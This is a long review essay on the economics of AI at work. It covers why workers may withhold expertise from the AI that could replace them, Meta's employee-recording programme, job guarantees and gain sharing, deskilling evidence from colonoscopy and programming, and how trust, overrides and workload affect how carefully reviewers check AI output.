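Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, model an AI twin, a system that learns to imitate one person's work and can make that person more productive. The more the worker trains it, the better it may perform, both with her help and alone, and the less effort her own work may take.

Her manager cannot see how hard she works and pays a bonus only for good results. To motivate her, the bonus must at least equal the cost of her effort divided by how much that effort raises the chance of success. This bonus leaves her with a gain even after the cost of her effort. The table uses invented figures to show how training changes that gain.

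| AI twin | Succeeds alone | Succeeds with her effort | Cost of her effort | Bonus for success | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 80% | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Trained mainly to work alone | 60% | 85% | 10 | 40 | 24 |
| Trained mainly to help her | 45% | 90% | 5 | 11.1 | 5 |

A worker has the least reason to train the AI twin that helps her most. That twin makes her work easier and succeeds more often, so her manager no longer needs to pay her much to do the work. A twin that performs well alone raises her bonus, because she could rely on its output instead of working and needs a larger reward to make the effort herself.

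Her manager may then replace her with the twin. If success is worth 100 more than failure, the manager nets 51 by keeping her with the better twin and 60 by using the twin alone. If success is worth 200 more, keeping her nets 136 and using the twin alone nets 120. A far-sighted worker therefore trains her twin more readily when mistakes are costly, and stops before it becomes good enough to replace her. A short-sighted one trains it as much as she can to make this month easier and may lose her job next year, though she has a better chance of keeping it if the twin goes out of date without her.

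Wu and Sundararajan disagree with Cullen and colleagues about what workers should fear. A better stand-alone AI always weakens a worker's position when her pay depends on what the employer could do without her, but it can strengthen her position when her pay depends on the employer's need to motivate her. The claims reviewer has a salary and no bonus meant to motivate her, so she is probably closer to the first case, while a freelancer paid by results may be closer to the second.

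### Workers who hide knowledge and workers who sell it

Survey evidence suggests that using AI can lead the same people to both share and hide more of their knowledge. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* (Liu, Gao and Yu, 2026) surveyed 428 knowledge workers in Shanghai in three waves. Those who used AI more reported more sharing and more hiding, and the link with sharing was substantially stronger. Heavier users also reported more confidence, which the researchers connect to sharing, and more job insecurity, which they connect to hiding. Both patterns were stronger among people who saw their workplace as competitive.

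Two earlier studies they cite also point to job insecurity as a reason for hiding knowledge. Kim and Kim followed 402 Korean employees and found that job insecurity caused by AI was associated with less psychological safety and more knowledge hiding. A study of 311 Chinese employees linked awareness of AI to knowledge hiding.

Researchers in this field define knowledge hiding as concealing knowledge from a person who asks for it. A claims reviewer might explain burst-pipe claims to a new colleague but keep the explanation out of a database. She might also do the reverse if she sees the colleague as a rival and the software as harmless. These surveys therefore do not measure withholding from AI systems, though they give reason to expect some. Their findings are also correlational, and people who hide knowledge may be more likely to see AI as a threat.

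Data workers, who label examples and rate outputs, have to teach AI to get paid. In a survey of American data workers reported by CWA, a union whose members include telephone and media workers, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs and 52 percent believed they were training it to replace other people's. Workers who expect this but need the pay can meet the minimum standard and keep their best judgment to themselves. The survey does not show how carefully anyone labelled.

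### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its American employees used their computers. Its Model Capability Initiative captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots so that AI agents could learn to use software as people do. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Andrew Bosworth, the company's technology chief, told employees that he expected agents to eventually "primarily do the work", while people would instruct the agents, check their results and help them improve.

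Meta was therefore relying on its staff for both oversight and training data. It promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews, but Bosworth told employees they could not opt out on their work laptops. In the same week, the company confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

Employees organized against the programme. In May they put up flyers in several American offices calling it an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and a union drive began in Britain, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition to end it. Some feared that Meta would use the recordings to build their replacements, while others worried about passwords, immigration papers and credit card details, so the petition does not measure fear of replacement alone.

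The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reports that a new Meta team of around 2,000 people was to build AI tools from the recordings, and that employees who joined would be safe from that month's layoffs. But Meta told managers that joining was not optional, and some employees called the transfers a "draft". Protection from one round of layoffs gives employees a reason to join the team, but little reason to share knowledge that could make them unnecessary by the next round.

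Meta made some concessions in June. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Meta also let people it had moved into AI training decide whether to stay, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

Meta then suspended the programme because of a security failure. An employee discovered that people across the company could open the recordings, and Outlook Business reports that Meta's first attempt to fix this did not work. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that taking part would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models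 on the data it had already collected.

The case shows that employees may resist collectively when an employer records them without asking. It does not show whether they also withheld knowledge, for example by moving conversations off their laptops, because nobody has published a comparison of their work before and after the recording began. Mouse movements may also be a poor substitute for explanations. A recording of the claims reviewer shows her opening and rejecting a repair estimate, but not necessarily what made her suspicious.

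### Job guarantees

An employer could try to win workers' cooperation by promising that nobody will lose their job because of what they teach the AI. The economists Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod considered a similar promise in a 1993 paper on Japanese firms. They argued that workers have less reason to hide labour-saving ideas if they are trained for several jobs. When an idea makes one task unnecessary, the employer can move these workers to another, and it is worth keeping them because they already know how to do it.

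At the insurer, this would mean training routine reviewers to investigate fires and suspected fraud before asking them to teach the system about burst pipes. The argument is theoretical, and one part of it fits AI less well. A labour-saving idea for one machine rarely threatens neighbouring jobs, but an AI that learns to handle burst pipes may soon learn to handle fires as well.

A job guarantee may also fail to stop workers from withholding expertise if it doesn't protect their pay. In the two-period example, the worker who shares everything keeps her job but still loses 30 because her pay falls, so guaranteeing only her job would not stop her from withholding. If the guarantee also kept her second-period pay at 50, she would end up with 100 and have no reason to withhold. Inflation and missed promotions could still erode that protection over time.

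Even a sincere promise can become too expensive to keep. In the late 1980s, the chipmaker Analog Devices began a programme in which employees looked for ways to improve quality. John Sterman, Nelson Repenning and Fred Kofman reported in 1997 that the share of usable chips doubled, production time halved and defects fell by 90%. But capacity grew faster than sales. The company came under financial pressure and laid people off, and commitment to the programme weakened.

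The study combines records and interviews from one company with a simulation model, so it can't show how much of the decline in commitment the layoffs caused. But a similar problem could plausibly arise with AI. If employees' corrections work well, the company's need for labour falls before it has found more customers, and the people who taught the system see colleagues leave. They may then stop teaching it, even if nobody intended the improvement to eliminate jobs.

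An employer can estimate in advance how long it would have to keep surplus staff. Suppose the AI lets ten reviewers do the work of 13. If the number of claims grows by 5 percent a year and a tenth of the reviewers leave each year without being replaced, the surplus disappears in under two years. If the AI doubles what each reviewer can do, it takes about four and a half years. The insurer may therefore find a guarantee easy to afford when the improvement is modest but unaffordable when the improvement is dramatic and reviewers need the guarantee most.

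### Sharing the gains

Paying workers for their knowledge doesn't require the employer to promise anything about future staffing, but it matters who gets the money. Suppose the claims reviewer could write a guide to burst-pipe claims that would save the insurer $50,000. The guide would also make each of the ten reviewers on her team one percentage point more likely to lose their job. If losing the job would cost each of them $60,000, the guide costs each reviewer $600 on average.

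A $1,000 bonus is enough to get her to write the guide. Her nine colleagues then lose an average of $600 each and get nothing in return. Individual data ownership has the same problem. They might reasonably ask her not to write the guide, and she might listen, since she has to work with them. If the insurer instead divides a fifth of the savings among all ten, each gets $1,000 and nobody on the team has a reason to object.

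But the shared payment may lead her to wait for a colleague to write the guide, because she gets the same $1,000 either way. The insurer could pay the author a little more than the others, or give reviewers time during the working day to write, so that she does not fall behind on her claims.

Workers also need a way to verify the savings. If the insurer alone decides how much the guide saved, it has a reason to understate the amount, much as workers have a reason to hide the time AI saves them. A payment based on something both sides can see, such as the number of claims each reviewer closes, is easier to trust, but it brings back the pressure to rush.

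The insurer could also stop using ordinary corrections for training unless the reviewer agrees. She could then fix a wrong letter without worrying about what the system would learn from the edit, and receive a share of the savings for the explanations she chose to contribute. The system would learn from fewer examples, and the insurer would have to keep records that prove it had left the other edits out. But a reviewer who wanted to keep her knowledge to herself could do so without sending a customer the wrong decision.

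## What partial replacement does to the workers who remain

An AI system that has learned from the claims staff may replace only some of them. Those who stay may work with software instead of a colleague, have more cases to handle, and doubt that their own jobs will last. All of this can affect how carefully they work, including how carefully they check the AI.

### A team that works in sequence

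People who work in sequence can keep one another careful, because each sees whether the previous person did their part. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models how this changes when an employer replaces one of them with AI.

Suppose three people handle each insurance claim. A clerk assembles the file, an assessor estimates the damage, and a case handler makes the decision. Doing a task properly takes each of them $10 worth of effort. A neglected task still turns out right half the time, and the claim ends well only if all three tasks turn out right. The insurer sees only how the claim ends, so it pays each person a bonus when the claim ends well.

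If the clerk neglects the file, the assessor has less reason to make an effort, because the claim may fail whatever she does. If she then neglects her task, the case handler has less reason to work too, and he neglects his. The clerk's neglect therefore cuts the chance of success from 100 percent to 12.5 percent. He knows this, so a bonus of $11.43 is enough to keep him working. The case handler needs $20 because nobody works after him, and his neglect alone would still leave a 50 percent chance of success.

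The AI in this model also costs $10 per task and always does its task properly. If it replaces the assessor, the clerk's neglect no longer spreads to the case handler, who sees a finished assessment and works as usual. The claim still has a 50 percent chance of ending well when the clerk neglects the task, so the clerk now needs $20 too.

| Arrangement | Clerk | Assessor | Case handler | Average cost per claim |
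|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | $11.43 | $13.33 | $20 | $44.76 |
| AI replaces the clerk | AI, $10 | $13.33 | $20 | $43.33 |
| AI replaces the assessor | $20 | AI, $10 | $20 | $50 |
| AI replaces the case handler | $13.33 | $20 | AI, $10 | $43.33 |
| AI replaces the clerk on 45% of claims and the case handler on 55% | $13.33 | $16.33 | $20 | $42.66 |

Replacing the assessor makes the team more expensive than it was without AI. The employer spends least by varying which worker the AI replaces from claim to claim, without telling the staff. Cheng and colleagues prove that in any three-person team of this kind, the employer never replaces the middle worker, who passes on the signal that keeps the others careful. The last worker, who is the best paid, faces the greatest risk of replacement.

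This discipline works only if people let a neglected claim go to waste, which makes it a strange one for an insurer to rely on. A conscientious assessor who repaired the clerk's file would weaken the discipline just as the AI does. Cheng and colleagues find that the employer would prefer an AI that also stops working when the previous person has neglected their task. With such an AI in the case handler's place, the cost per claim in the example falls to $34.76. A version that sent an incomplete file back to the clerk instead of working around the gaps would be kinder to customers.

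Many employers give every worker an AI assistant instead of replacing anyone outright. In the model, this is never better than the best full replacement, because the assistant's share of the work makes it harder to tell whether the worker did theirs.

The model is of limited use as a guide to oversight because its AI never makes mistakes, so nobody needs to check it and the workers watch only one another. A last worker whose job was to catch the AI's errors would be more valuable than the case handler in the example. Cheng and colleagues offer no data of their own, but they cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and two colleagues in which adding AI to teams disrupted coordination and could reduce individual effort.

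### When adequate work is enough

An employer may also redesign the remaining jobs to require less care. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only a little easier.

Suppose correctly reviewing a day's batch of claims is worth $1,200 to the insurer. The reviewer always gets the batch right if she works carefully, and gets it right 80 percent of the time if she does an adequate job. The insurer cannot see how carefully she works, and her best alternative to this job is worth $250 a day.

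| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Her effort for careful review | $200 | $180 |
| Her effort for adequate review | $100 | $40 |
| Pay per correct batch that makes her careful | $500 | $700 |
| Insurer's profit from careful review | $700 | $500 |
| Flat daily pay for adequate review | $350 | $290 |
| Insurer's average profit from adequate review | $610 | $670 |

AI makes both kinds of review easier, but it widens the difference in effort between them from $100 to $140. The insurer would therefore have to pay a larger reward for careful review, so it switches to the undemanding job. Its profit falls from $700 to $670, the reviewer's gain after effort falls from $300 to $250, and one batch in five now contains a mistake.

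The insurer and the worker would both be better off without the AI, but the insurer may be unable to prevent her from using it. If she used a chatbot on her own while the insurer kept paying her $500 per correct batch, she would gain $320 from careful review and $360 from adequate review, so she would switch from careful to adequate review.

Fahn and colleagues mainly model people who produce the work themselves, but they suggest the same logic applies to people who check and refine an AI's first draft. If so, an employer could keep a human reviewer on every case and still decide careful review is not worth paying for. In the example, careful review was worth paying for before AI if a correct batch was worth at least $750. With AI, the batch must be worth at least $2,050. Employers would still pay for careful review where mistakes are very expensive for them.

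A reviewer with better alternatives is more likely to keep the careful job. If she could earn the equivalent of $420 a day elsewhere, even the undemanding job would have to pay well, and the insurer would do at least as well by paying for careful work. If AI reduces demand for reviewers across the industry, their alternatives get worse and undemanding jobs become more profitable for employers, which is worrying for oversight.

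The assumption about effort is based on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, and it may not hold for checking. A tool that links each statement in a draft to the page of the file that supports it might make careful review much easier and skimming only slightly easier, which would strengthen the incentive to review carefully.

### Contributing less to work that AI began

Even with the same pay, people may put less effort into a task if they think a machine has already done the interesting part. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested this in *When AI Does the Work* with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in early 2025. All participants rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. A random half read that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the rest read that a marketing professional had. Participants rated how meaningful the task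 was before and after seeing the slogans, and could suggest one of their own at the end.

The AI label lowered the task's meaning by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is a small effect. It also made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to suggest a slogan. About 26 percent did so overall, so this is a reduction of roughly 13 percent. (Brookings calls it a 13 percent increase in its summary, which is a slip.)

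Most of the reduction came from the Dutch participants, who were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to contribute. The American estimate was below one point and not statistically different from zero, but too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the Dutch one. An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson found a difference in the opposite direction. People who thought AI had written a short story transcribed about 19 percent more words in a later task than people who thought a human had written it. This comparison includes only people who chose to do the task in order to read the story's ending.

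Nikolova and colleagues measured whether people volunteered an idea, not whether they looked for mistakes. The claims reviewer might stop suggesting better wording for letters and still read every exclusion in the policy. The result is therefore better evidence about what employees do unasked, such as writing up a recurring fault, than about routine checking. The task also took only minutes, and participants did not work with an AI system themselves.

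### Why learn a job that may disappear

Checking requires expertise, which takes effort to acquire and maintain. Suppose a course on fire damage would take 40 hours of the reviewer's evenings, which she values at $1,600. It would earn her $500 a year in bonuses and save the insurer $4,000 a year in mistakes. If she expects to do this work for another ten years, the course would earn her $5,000, so she takes it. If she expects AI to take over in two years, it would earn her only $1,000, so she skips it, even though it would still save the insurer $8,000.

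The insurer could solve this by running the course during working hours. Training that other employers value would also help, as would a job guarantee, which would give her longer to benefit. But managers who expect to need no reviewers in two years may not want to pay for training either. Fahn and colleagues cite several theoretical papers on related risks to junior staff, including one by Bárány and Koren on how AI can shrink teams and take away chances to learn from colleagues.

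Skills can also fade through disuse, without anyone choosing to neglect them. A reviewer who expects to keep her job until retirement may get worse at judging claims because the AI now judges them first. Regular practice would help her but would do less for a colleague who sees no point in improving. The studies that follow mostly concern disuse or learning with AI, and did not test whether expecting replacement made people invest less in their skills.

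### Evidence of skills lost through disuse

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results for 1,443 procedures done without the AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these procedures in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

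A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study compared two periods without a control group. The patients may have differed between the periods, or something else may have changed over the winter.

Two other studies found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

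| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it, although the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skills may have declined only temporarily, because they were still using AI for other patients during the same months.

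That explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). In that study, one centre installed AI in half its examination rooms, so its doctors also did both kinds of procedure over the same period. Detection without AI did not decline over three years. The doctors may have been improving anyway, which could hide a small loss. Together, the three studies make lasting harm to experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish result alone did, but they do not rule out a temporary dip.

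Programmers report getting less practice at some activities that checking depends on. In a November 2026 survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often read documentation, stepped through code to find a fault or reviewed colleagues' changes. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. The survey measured reported activity, so it shows less practice but not necessarily less skill.

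In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. One said that with output so easy to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." A security engineer described a clever proposal from Claude that only someone with experience would recognize as dangerous. Another employee expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Disuse of skills and fear of replacement were therefore both present in this workforce, but the interviews cannot show whether the people who expected to become irrelevant were the ones who had stopped learning.

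In two studies, people learned more when they used AI to understand the material than when they had it do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, describes both. In one, Anthropic had 52 mostly junior software engineers write code with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. In the other, a trial with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

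Two people can produce the same work with AI even though one has been learning from it and the other has let it replace practice. An employer may not notice the difference while the AI is running. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point with records from 10,419 competitive programmers, and its evidence suggests that testing people without AI helps tell them apart.

The insurer could have each reviewer decide a few claims a week before seeing the AI's draft. This would give reviewers practice and show whether their skills are fading. The rotation in the model by Cheng and colleagues could have a similar benefit, since people would still do the whole task on some claims, although in the model the only reason to rotate is to save on pay.

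### More output for each reviewer

The remaining workers may also have too much to check. At Anthropic, the number of code changes that each engineer completed per day rose by 67 percent when the company adopted Claude Code. If every change needs one colleague's approval, each engineer also has 67 percent more changes to review, and 40 percent less time for each one if they spend the same hours reviewing. The figure doesn't measure errors in the changes, and the company could not tell where its engineers spent the time that AI saved.

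At the software company studied by He and colleagues, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, while the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed the same. With twice as many changes, the same share means about twice as many reversals, and somebody has to find and repair each faulty change.

In both companies, the extra load came from higher output. Layoffs can create the same pressure without any growth in output. Suppose ten claims reviewers handle 2,000 AI-drafted letters a day, of which 20 are wrong. Each reviewer has 2.4 minutes per letter, which is just enough for a check that catches 80 percent of errors, so four wrong letters go out. If the insurer lets five reviewers go, the other five have time to check only half of the letters this way. If they choose which letters to check at random, they catch eight errors, and 12 wrong letters go out. The number would return to four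 only if the AI made a third as many mistakes.

The reviewers can do better by choosing which drafts to check. If 15 of the 20 errors are in the half they pick, they catch 12 and eight wrong letters go out. But picking well takes expertise that fades without practice, and the insurer may have laid off the people who knew where the errors usually were.

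## What company rollouts show about trust and deployment design

Most studies of company rollouts measure how many workers use an AI system, how often they follow its advice or how much they produce. Very few record which of the AI's outputs were wrong, so the rest cannot show directly whether workers caught its errors. The studies do show who follows AI advice, how this changes with experience and how employers can influence it.

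### Support workers who came to follow the AI

The best-known rollout took place at a large American company that sells business software. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer small businesses' technical questions by chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used GPT-3, an early large language model, to suggest replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

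Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed overall, but both fell slightly among the most skilled agents.

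The agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions on average, counting replies they typed themselves that closely resembled the AI's. Those who followed the most suggestions in their first month became nearly 25 percent more productive, compared with 10 percent for those who followed the fewest. Following the suggestions may have caused this difference, or the agents with the most to gain may have followed more of them. The study did not record how many suggestions were good, so the agents may have followed too few or too many.

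Agents followed more of the AI's advice over time. Those with over a year's experience started by following about 30 percent of it and the newest 37 percent, but the two groups converged within five months. The most skilled agents increased their adherence as quickly as everyone else, even though the AI slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of these agents may have relied on it too much, because accepting an adequate suggestion is easier than writing a better reply.

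Their pay may have encouraged this. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. The bonus targets included chats per hour and the share of problems resolved. An agent who spends time improving an already adequate reply may complete fewer chats per hour without resolving more problems.

Agents also seem to have learned from following the AI. During software outages, those who had followed it closely still handled chats faster than they had before the rollout, while those who had often ignored it did not. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason not to treat following the AI closely as a sign of fading skills.

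### Better ratings without better solutions

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomized test of a similar assistant in early 2024. It gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support agents for four weeks. The assistant diagnosed customers' problems with their orders and proposed solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used its suggestions in only 21.5 percent of chats. About 18 percent of the agents never used it, and 6 percent used it in every chat.

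Access to the assistant shortened chats by about 1 percent and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But it didn't solve more problems. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38 percent of chats, just as often as they did without the assistant.

Agents who had been in the top fifth for customer ratings got lower ratings with the AI assistant, and more of their customers contacted support again. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. The assistant may therefore have disrupted their routine, which is a different problem from failing to notice bad suggestions.

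Over the four weeks, agents sent a growing share of suggestions without editing them, while the share they edited stayed about the same. They may have learned which suggestions were reliable, or they may have started reading them less carefully. To tell the difference, Alibaba would need to know which suggestions were wrong and how often agents sent those.

### What encouragement and training do

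Employers can strongly influence whether people use AI at all. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), an update of their 2025 paper. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one at work. The share was 57 percent where the employer only provided a chatbot, 69 percent where it only offered training, 76 percent where it only encouraged use, and 93 percent where it did all three.

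These are associations, and employers may promote AI most where it is most useful. But the differences remained when Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers with similar tasks in similar firms.

Workers whose employers encouraged AI use reported saving more time. Those who received training without encouragement reported smaller benefits, perhaps because some employers offer training mainly to prevent misuse. Trained workers were especially likely to report new tasks in AI ethics and compliance. A company that judged its training by time saved might therefore cut the part that helps oversight most.

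In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Across all workplaces, 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. These included teachers trying to detect homework written by AI. The survey doesn't show how many errors this new oversight work catches.

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the survey answers to official earnings records and found that chatbots had no detectable effect on users' pay two years after ChatGPT's launch, even among users who had taken on new AI-related tasks. They did not report pay for reviewers separately, but the result suggests that employers were mostly adding AI-related tasks to people's jobs without raising their pay.

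### How more trust can mean less checking

The claims reviewer has to trust the system enough to start from its drafts, but not so much that she stops checking them. Suppose she decides claims by hand when she thinks more than 20 percent of drafts are wrong, because she would have to redo so many. As in the earlier example with a $25 stake and a $1 check, she checks drafts only if she thinks more than 5 percent are wrong.

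In fact, 8 percent are wrong. A check catches 80 percent of errors and never makes a correct draft wrong. She gets 6 percent of claims wrong when she works by hand.

| Share of drafts she thinks are wrong | What she does | Claims handled with AI | Drafts accepted | Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Decides by hand | 0% | None | 60 |
| 10% | Checks every draft | 100% | 93.6% | 16 |
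| 3% | Approves without checking | 100% | 100% | 80 |

A campaign that persuades her to move from the first row to the second benefits customers. If it continues until she reaches the third, five times as many mistakes get through, but her manager would see no sign of a problem because adoption stays at 100 percent and adherence rises. The reviewer in the first row refuses to use AI, which would count as sabotage in Writer's survey, yet she makes fewer mistakes than the one who trusts the system completely.

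In the third row, she trusts the system more than its accuracy justifies. An employer can help by telling reviewers the measured error rate for each kind of claim and updating it after every new version. She could then trust the drafts for windscreens and be suspicious of those for burst pipes.

Workers who distrust an AI won't necessarily check its work. In Almog's study, freelancers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see their choices, but they became no better at spotting its mistakes.

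### When people overrule good advice

Much of the field evidence on overrides comes from tools older than today's language models. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, published in a journal in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they wanted. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired before.

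Some managers often chose a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red applicant over either. The people they hired left sooner than those hired by managers who followed the test more closely, and showed no sign of being more productive while they stayed. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of these choices came from bias or error, since managers who overruled the test only when they knew something useful should have made better hires. The data cover hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test.

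Evidence from pretrial courts is similar. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to show that an algorithm could have chosen whom to detain more accurately than judges did. Those judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study doesn't show that they ignored them, as is often claimed. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who did receive algorithmic recommendations. When these judges overrode a recommendation, 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. A ban on overrides would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the 10 percent who did better than the algorithm.

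Radiologists can underuse good advice without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI outperformed most of them, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve them.

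The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions, but usually not far enough. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the doctor and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Confident AI predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse.

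Professionals may underuse AI for different reasons than other people. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the participants in their fact-checking experiment, using a scale on which 1 is roughly the right weight to give a piece of evidence. The radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.87 and the AI 0.26. The fact-checking participants gave their own judgment 1.6 and the AI 0.8. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves. If so, training for radiologists should focus on what the AI can do, and training for amateurs should focus on their own mistakes.

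Shops have more experience than hospitals with staff who can override software. In 2010, Karel van Donselaar and colleagues examined a supermarket chain whose managers regularly changed the orders an automated system proposed. The managers moved deliveries from busy days to quiet ones, and their high override rate revealed that the system's designers had not accounted for the work of unpacking and shelving goods.

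Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at an American car-parts retailer on whether merchants should be able to override a stocking tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6 percent overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because past data are less informative about new products.

Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied a tool that recommended clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara. Managers paid more attention to unsold stock than to revenue, and often departed from the tool's recommendations. When Zara drew their attention to revenue but still let them set the prices, they followed the tool more often and revenue rose.

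### The claim that 95 percent of pilots failed

In August 2025, news outlets reported an MIT finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The finding came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by MIT's Project NANDA, which reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of companies or pilots.

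The figure covers AI tools that companies build or buy for a particular task. According to the report, 60 percent of organizations had evaluated such tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use. By these numbers, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and many of the other 95 percent of organizations never ran one. For general-purpose chatbots, the report put successful use at about 40 percent.

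Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might not qualify if nobody could see the difference in the accounts. According to the report, its figures come from interviews, not official company data, and organizations may define success differently.

The report mainly blamed the failures on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's work. Participants rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle, which may be why some people blame workers, but these ratings are opinions about causes. Concern about the quality of AI output came second, and workers may be unwilling to adopt a tool because its output is poor. The report also found that employees at over 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, so they were probably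 not resisting AI in general.

The report does not show that resistance caused pilots to fail. It did not compare similar tools in workplaces with more and less willing staff, or test whether changing something that affects willingness, such as a job guarantee, made more pilots succeed. It also did not measure whether employees checked the AI's output, so a pilot could count as a success even if they approved everything without reading it.

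### Final say, adjustments and reasons

The evidence on overrides supports neither giving workers complete freedom nor making the AI's answer final. An insurer could start by letting reviewers override any draft and auditing a sample of their decisions. If overrides usually improve decisions on burst-pipe claims but make decisions on windscreen claims worse, the insurer could keep the reviewer's decision final for burst pipes and require a second opinion for windscreens. The car-parts retailer could have used its results this way.

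Employees want to keep the power to override AI, according to a pilot survey of workers and managers, mainly in the United States and Hungary, reported in INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work* (2026). The survey used a convenience sample of students, alumni and business contacts, so the result is weak evidence about employees in general.

Letting people adjust an AI's output makes them more willing to use it. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2018, people chose an imperfect forecasting model much more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if they could change them only slightly. The size of the permitted changes hardly mattered. The model usually forecast better than they did, so using it improved their forecasts. But small adjustments don't help much when the AI is badly wrong. A reviewer who can change a $50,000 settlement by at most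 2 percent, or $1,000, may feel more in control but cannot correct a $20,000 mistake.

Companies can also show workers how confident the AI is. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing three levels of confidence worked as well as showing an exact probability. Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. Checking confident answers less is useful if the scores are accurate, but it becomes dangerous when the AI is often confidently wrong.

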